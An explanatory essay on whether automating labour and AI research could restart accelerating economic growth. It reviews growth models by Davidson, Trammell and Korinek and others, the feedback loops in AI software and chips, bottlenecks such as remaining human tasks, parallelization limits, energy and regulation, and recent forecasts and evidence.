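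Dietrich Vollrath's *Fully Grown* points to the shift from goods to services, where productivity is harder to raise. Benjamin Jones's review of Davidson's report, *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, describes how this can hold back a whole economy. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. But as farming became more productive, food became cheaper, and agriculture fell from about half of American output to a couple of percent. Further gains in farming now add little to total growth, while slower-improving services such as health care and transport take up more of the economy.

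This could explain why rapid progress in computing has not made the whole economy accelerate, but it fits poorly with the timing of the change around 1900. Farming's share of the American economy was already shrinking during the nineteenth century, when growth was speeding up, because workers were moving into factories where productivity was rising quickly. The large shift into services came later, after growth had levelled off.

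## Could AI labour restore the loop?

If growth stopped accelerating because output no longer produced more people, it might start again once output could buy a substitute for them. Davidson explores this with an invented case in which Google announces tomorrow that it has built robots that can do any job a person can do, for less money. Total labour is then human labour plus robot labour, and anyone with money can add to it. The number of robots, R, changes like any other stock of machines:

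dR/dt = s·Y − δ·R

where s is the share of output that goes into new robots and δ is the share of robots that wear out each year. More output buys more robots, and the robots produce more output and more ideas. Labour is accumulable again, as it was before 1880.

A human worker takes about twenty years to raise, while a robot takes only as long as a factory needs to build it, plus a few minutes to copy the software onto it. High wages lead parents to have fewer children, which helped to break the old loop, but they would strengthen the new one by leading firms to replace expensive workers with robots. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that rising wages would eventually make such robots profitable even if they never became cheaper.

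Parents' time limits human population growth to about 3% a year. Chips, energy and money limit AI labour, but so far they have allowed much faster growth. According to Trammell and Korinek, the total computing power of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Economic output can already be used to buy more computing power, but premise 5 still requires AI that can do researchers' work and robots that can do everyone else's.

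### How much work machines must do

Robots that do every job are an extreme case. To find out how much automation would be enough, Davidson uses the model adapted from Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which factories and laboratories both use capital. Capital now includes AI labour. If its share is α in production and β in research, growth accelerates when

β/(1 − α) > 1 − φ

Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises by 1% directly, people invest part of the gain, and the new capital raises output further. In the end, output and capital are both 1/(1 − α)% higher. Capital's share of research is β, so research input rises by β/(1 − α)%. But ideas are now harder to find, so keeping technology growing at the same rate takes (1 − φ)% more research input. Growth accelerates if β/(1 − α) is greater than 1 − φ.

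With φ at −2, close to the estimate by Bloom and colleagues, the left-hand side has to exceed 3:

| Case | α | β | β/(1 − α) | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's recent share in both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | No |
| Machines replace people in research only | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | No |
| Tipping point with equal shares | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | Only above this point |
| Machines replace people in production only | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 | Yes |
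| Machines replace people in both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | Yes |

The missing tenth in the automated cases goes to land, which machines cannot replace. Capital's share had risen by only about 5% in the twenty years before 2021, so Davidson thought it unlikely to reach 0.75 within a couple of decades, though it might by 2100. He gives the exact tipping point little weight because it disappears in more general models, where the important question is whether enough capital can completely replace a worker.

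The second row shows why automating research may not be enough. Research machines depend on an economy that still needs people for production. A 1% improvement in technology pays for only 1.5% more research input, but research needs 3% more. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion. If r is a third, automating research alone raises technology's long-run growth rate from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 0.5% instead of 0.33%.

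Growth could still become much faster for a while first. Less than 2% of American GDP goes into information-processing equipment, so spending on automated researchers could multiply many times before the economy ran short of resources for it. In that time, the automated researchers might also work out how to automate production, which would make the acceleration permanent.

Automating production has a larger effect, even without automated research. In the simplest version of Trammell and Korinek's model, output is

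Y = A·K + B·L

where K is capital, L is labour, B is the productivity of labour, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Machines can then multiply by building more machines, without any new ideas. If A also rises, the growth rate itself goes up, so the robots might double in number in the first year and triple in the second.

Land slows this down. If its share is 5%, output in the long run grows at a steady twenty times the rate of technological progress. Today, with capital's share at about a third, output per person grows only one and a half times as fast as technology. Technological progress of 1% a year would produce growth of 20% instead of 1.5%. That is below Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth, but no frontier economy has ever come close to growing at 20%.

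This result would hold even if the step-change view were right and population had never affected the pace of invention. The historical argument suggests that extra minds have sped up invention before, which is a reason to expect more than a single jump. Trammell and Korinek's model of automated production and research is formally the same as Kremer's, with capital in place of people. So premise 5 could be true even if premise 2 is wrong, but the case for continued acceleration would then rest on theory and on evidence from modern research.

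### Automating AI research first

AI companies are automating their own research long before robots can run the economy. The economy-wide estimate of r may be too low for this kind of research. For computer chips, r is about 5. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for AI software are between 1.2 and 1.9, as cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

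The software loop has a higher threshold than Kremer's. In his model, a 1% improvement in technology could feed 3% more people, so r only had to exceed a third. A 1% improvement in the efficiency of AI software lets the same chips run 1% more AI researchers, so r has to exceed 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at the estimated values and nothing else slowed it. However, the estimates come from limited data, and experiments also use computing power. If the computing power they need grows in proportion to the largest models, better software could not sustain an explosion by itself.

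The effect of AI progress on growth also depends on whether it makes AI more efficient or more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes efficiency gains as "population growth for AI labor", because they increase the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run. Capability gains raise the limit on what automated research can achieve, but in that model they leave the AI population fixed. Without efficiency gains, growth therefore eventually fades, as it does in a semi-endogenous model with a fixed number of people.

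Software is only one possible loop. AI could also design better chips, or help factories produce more of them. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in a semi-endogenous growth model. The model divides research into a network of sectors, in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips let software laboratories run more AI researchers, and better software helps engineers design chips. In addition to this technological loop, the model has an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research.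 Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on this model and shows how to add up the loops. The strength of each loop is the product of the percentage responses along it. If a 1% improvement in software raises computing efficiency by 1%, and that raises research input by 0.7%, the loop has a strength of 0.7. Suppose the extra output also pays for enough chips to raise research input by another 0.5%. If φ is 0, growth accelerates when the combined strength exceeds 1. The two loops have a combined strength of 1.2, so growth accelerates even though neither loop is strong enough alone.

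Davidson and colleagues then ran a simple simulation with parameters set to match recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that a quantity in the model becomes infinite, as population does in Kremer's accelerating equation. Nothing real can become infinite, so the result means growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

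Five per cent is far below the 75% tipping point in Davidson's earlier calculation. Much of the difference probably comes from the returns to research. The earlier calculation used an estimate for the whole American economy, while the simulation follows trends in AI, where technology has improved much faster for each extra researcher. The six-year figure therefore depends on those high returns lasting. It also assumes that software research is fully automated, and a laboratory that still needed people for a few essential tasks might progress far more slowly. Davidson and colleagues find that the result holds despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

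### Tasks that still need people

The 2017 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones shows how a few human tasks could hold back a largely automated economy. In its model, output depends on many tasks, and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another. Automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only for a while, because the remaining human tasks limit output as machines become plentiful.

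In Trammell and Korinek's version of the model, suppose a 1% change in the relative cost of two tasks changes the relative amounts of them that firms use by 0.5%. With unlimited machines, maximum output is then proportional to the number of workers divided by the square of the share of tasks that need people. If that share falls from 20% to 10%, workers can concentrate on half as many tasks, and maximum output quadruples. If the share then stays at 10%, growth eventually slows again. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year would sustain faster growth, and automating an increasing fraction could keep growth accelerating as long as technology also improved.

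The same problem arises in research. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. An AI that could read every paper on cancer in an afternoon would not shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

Davidson replies that firms would have strong incentives to automate the last essential tasks or reorganize work to avoid them. People may also keep inventing new jobs, as they have in the past, but Trammell and Korinek point out that human abilities are finite, so machines that had all of them could do the new jobs too. The exceptions would be work that people want a person to do, such as childcare, sport or religious services. People could keep doing this work without slowing the production of machines, so the objection is a stronger argument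 against a rapid rise in everything people consume than against explosive growth in chips, robots and research.

### Too many researchers at once

Kremer's equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. That may be accurate enough for a human population that grows by a few per cent a year. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) argues that this assumption is implausible when the number of AI researchers grows extremely fast. However many engineers join a robot factory, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test one improvement before designing the next.

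Better tools can relax this limit. An accurate simulator of the factory, for instance, would let engineers test many changes at once. The outcome depends on how quickly such tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the explosion goes ahead as in the standard models.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
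- If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The last outcome would look like another Industrial Revolution on the step-change view.

Copies of one AI model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr. The old loop added people with different experiences and ideas, whereas copying a model adds much less variety.

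In other ways, AI researchers should work together better than people do. They can share code and results instantly, and a new copy needs no training. Laboratories could also copy only their best AI researcher. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, whose work Trammell and Korinek cite, argue that average ability among human researchers fell as more people entered the profession. Allowing for this raises their estimate of r from about a third to three-fifths. A higher r would make an acceleration easier to reach, but automating research alone would still not be enough to cause one across the whole economy.

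Trammell proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring how much more the larger teams achieve. Researchers have barely studied this question, but a model that ignores the limit on how much extra agents can add in a fixed time could be wrong about whether an explosion is possible and when it would happen.

### Energy, materials and regulation

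Payments for natural resources make up less than 5% of output, and Trammell and Korinek see no sign that this share is rising much. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. That leaves plenty of room at today's growth rates, but if output grew by 30% a year and energy use rose in step, energy use would match the supply from sunlight in little more than three decades. Resources are therefore unlikely to prevent a growth explosion from starting, but they could end one fairly soon.

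Regulation, slow physical experiments and the time people need to adapt could slow growth much earlier. Davidson replies that a single country willing to remove such obstacles would be enough, and that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018. But China was adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, and 30% annual growth is about three times as fast. He also notes that bacteria can double their numbers in ten minutes. This shows that rapid growth is physically possible, but it is little evidence of how quickly power stations can be built and approved.

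Faster innovation could also discourage investment in research. In some growth models, companies pay for research because an invention earns them profits until a rival improves on it. If automated laboratories produced improvements every few weeks, those profits would disappear too quickly to repay the cost. Trammell and Korinek note that automating research may then not raise growth at all. This objection is weaker where governments fund research, or where one company can profit from a series of its own improvements.

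### Forecasts and current evidence

In 2021 Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. He gave a 45% chance that, by 2080, AI would be able to do any job that a highly skilled person can do remotely. He gave an 80% chance that such AI would tend to produce explosive growth, and a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying 80% by 75% gives a 60% chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives by 2080, and multiplying that by 45% gives 27%. He then added a small allowance for other causes and rounded the total to about 30%. Davidson said that on a different day he might have given any figure from 15% to 60%.

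Most growth experts would have given a far lower figure. Those in Christensen's 2018 survey, which Davidson cites, expected world income per person to grow by about 2.1% a year until 2100, and all were at least 90% confident that the average would stay below 5%. They were not asked to consider advanced AI.

Davidson's 45% now looks low. At the AI company Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. In August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only general direction from people, up from 1% in March. But AI could write most of the code without doing most of the research, and these figures do not measure how much faster the research is going.

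Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI could keep AI progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measured AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came into use, which is too low but has been rising.

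The estimate may also miss part of the effect, because Cunningham and colleagues' model counts only the research work that AI systems do themselves. It leaves out their skill at choosing which experiments to run, which makes each unit of computing power more useful. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts at this skill and estimated how quickly the systems are improving. When that estimate replaced an earlier assumption in a forecasting model, the share of simulations in which better judgement alone kept speeding up AI progress rose from 51% to 88%. That result depends on assumptions about parts of research judgement that the test did not measure.

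Trammell and Korinek found that growth in the wider economy had not sped up by 2025, and that any increase in capital's share of income was modest and had other likely explanations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, whom they cite, found only modest productivity gains from language models.

This is weaker evidence against a research-led explosion than it seems, because AI could speed up its own development for some time before the effect showed in GDP. That delay also makes the research-led version of the theory harder to test in advance. An explosion led by automated production should be easier to predict, because companies would first have to build large numbers of machines that build other machines. Trammell and Korinek found little sign of such construction in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.
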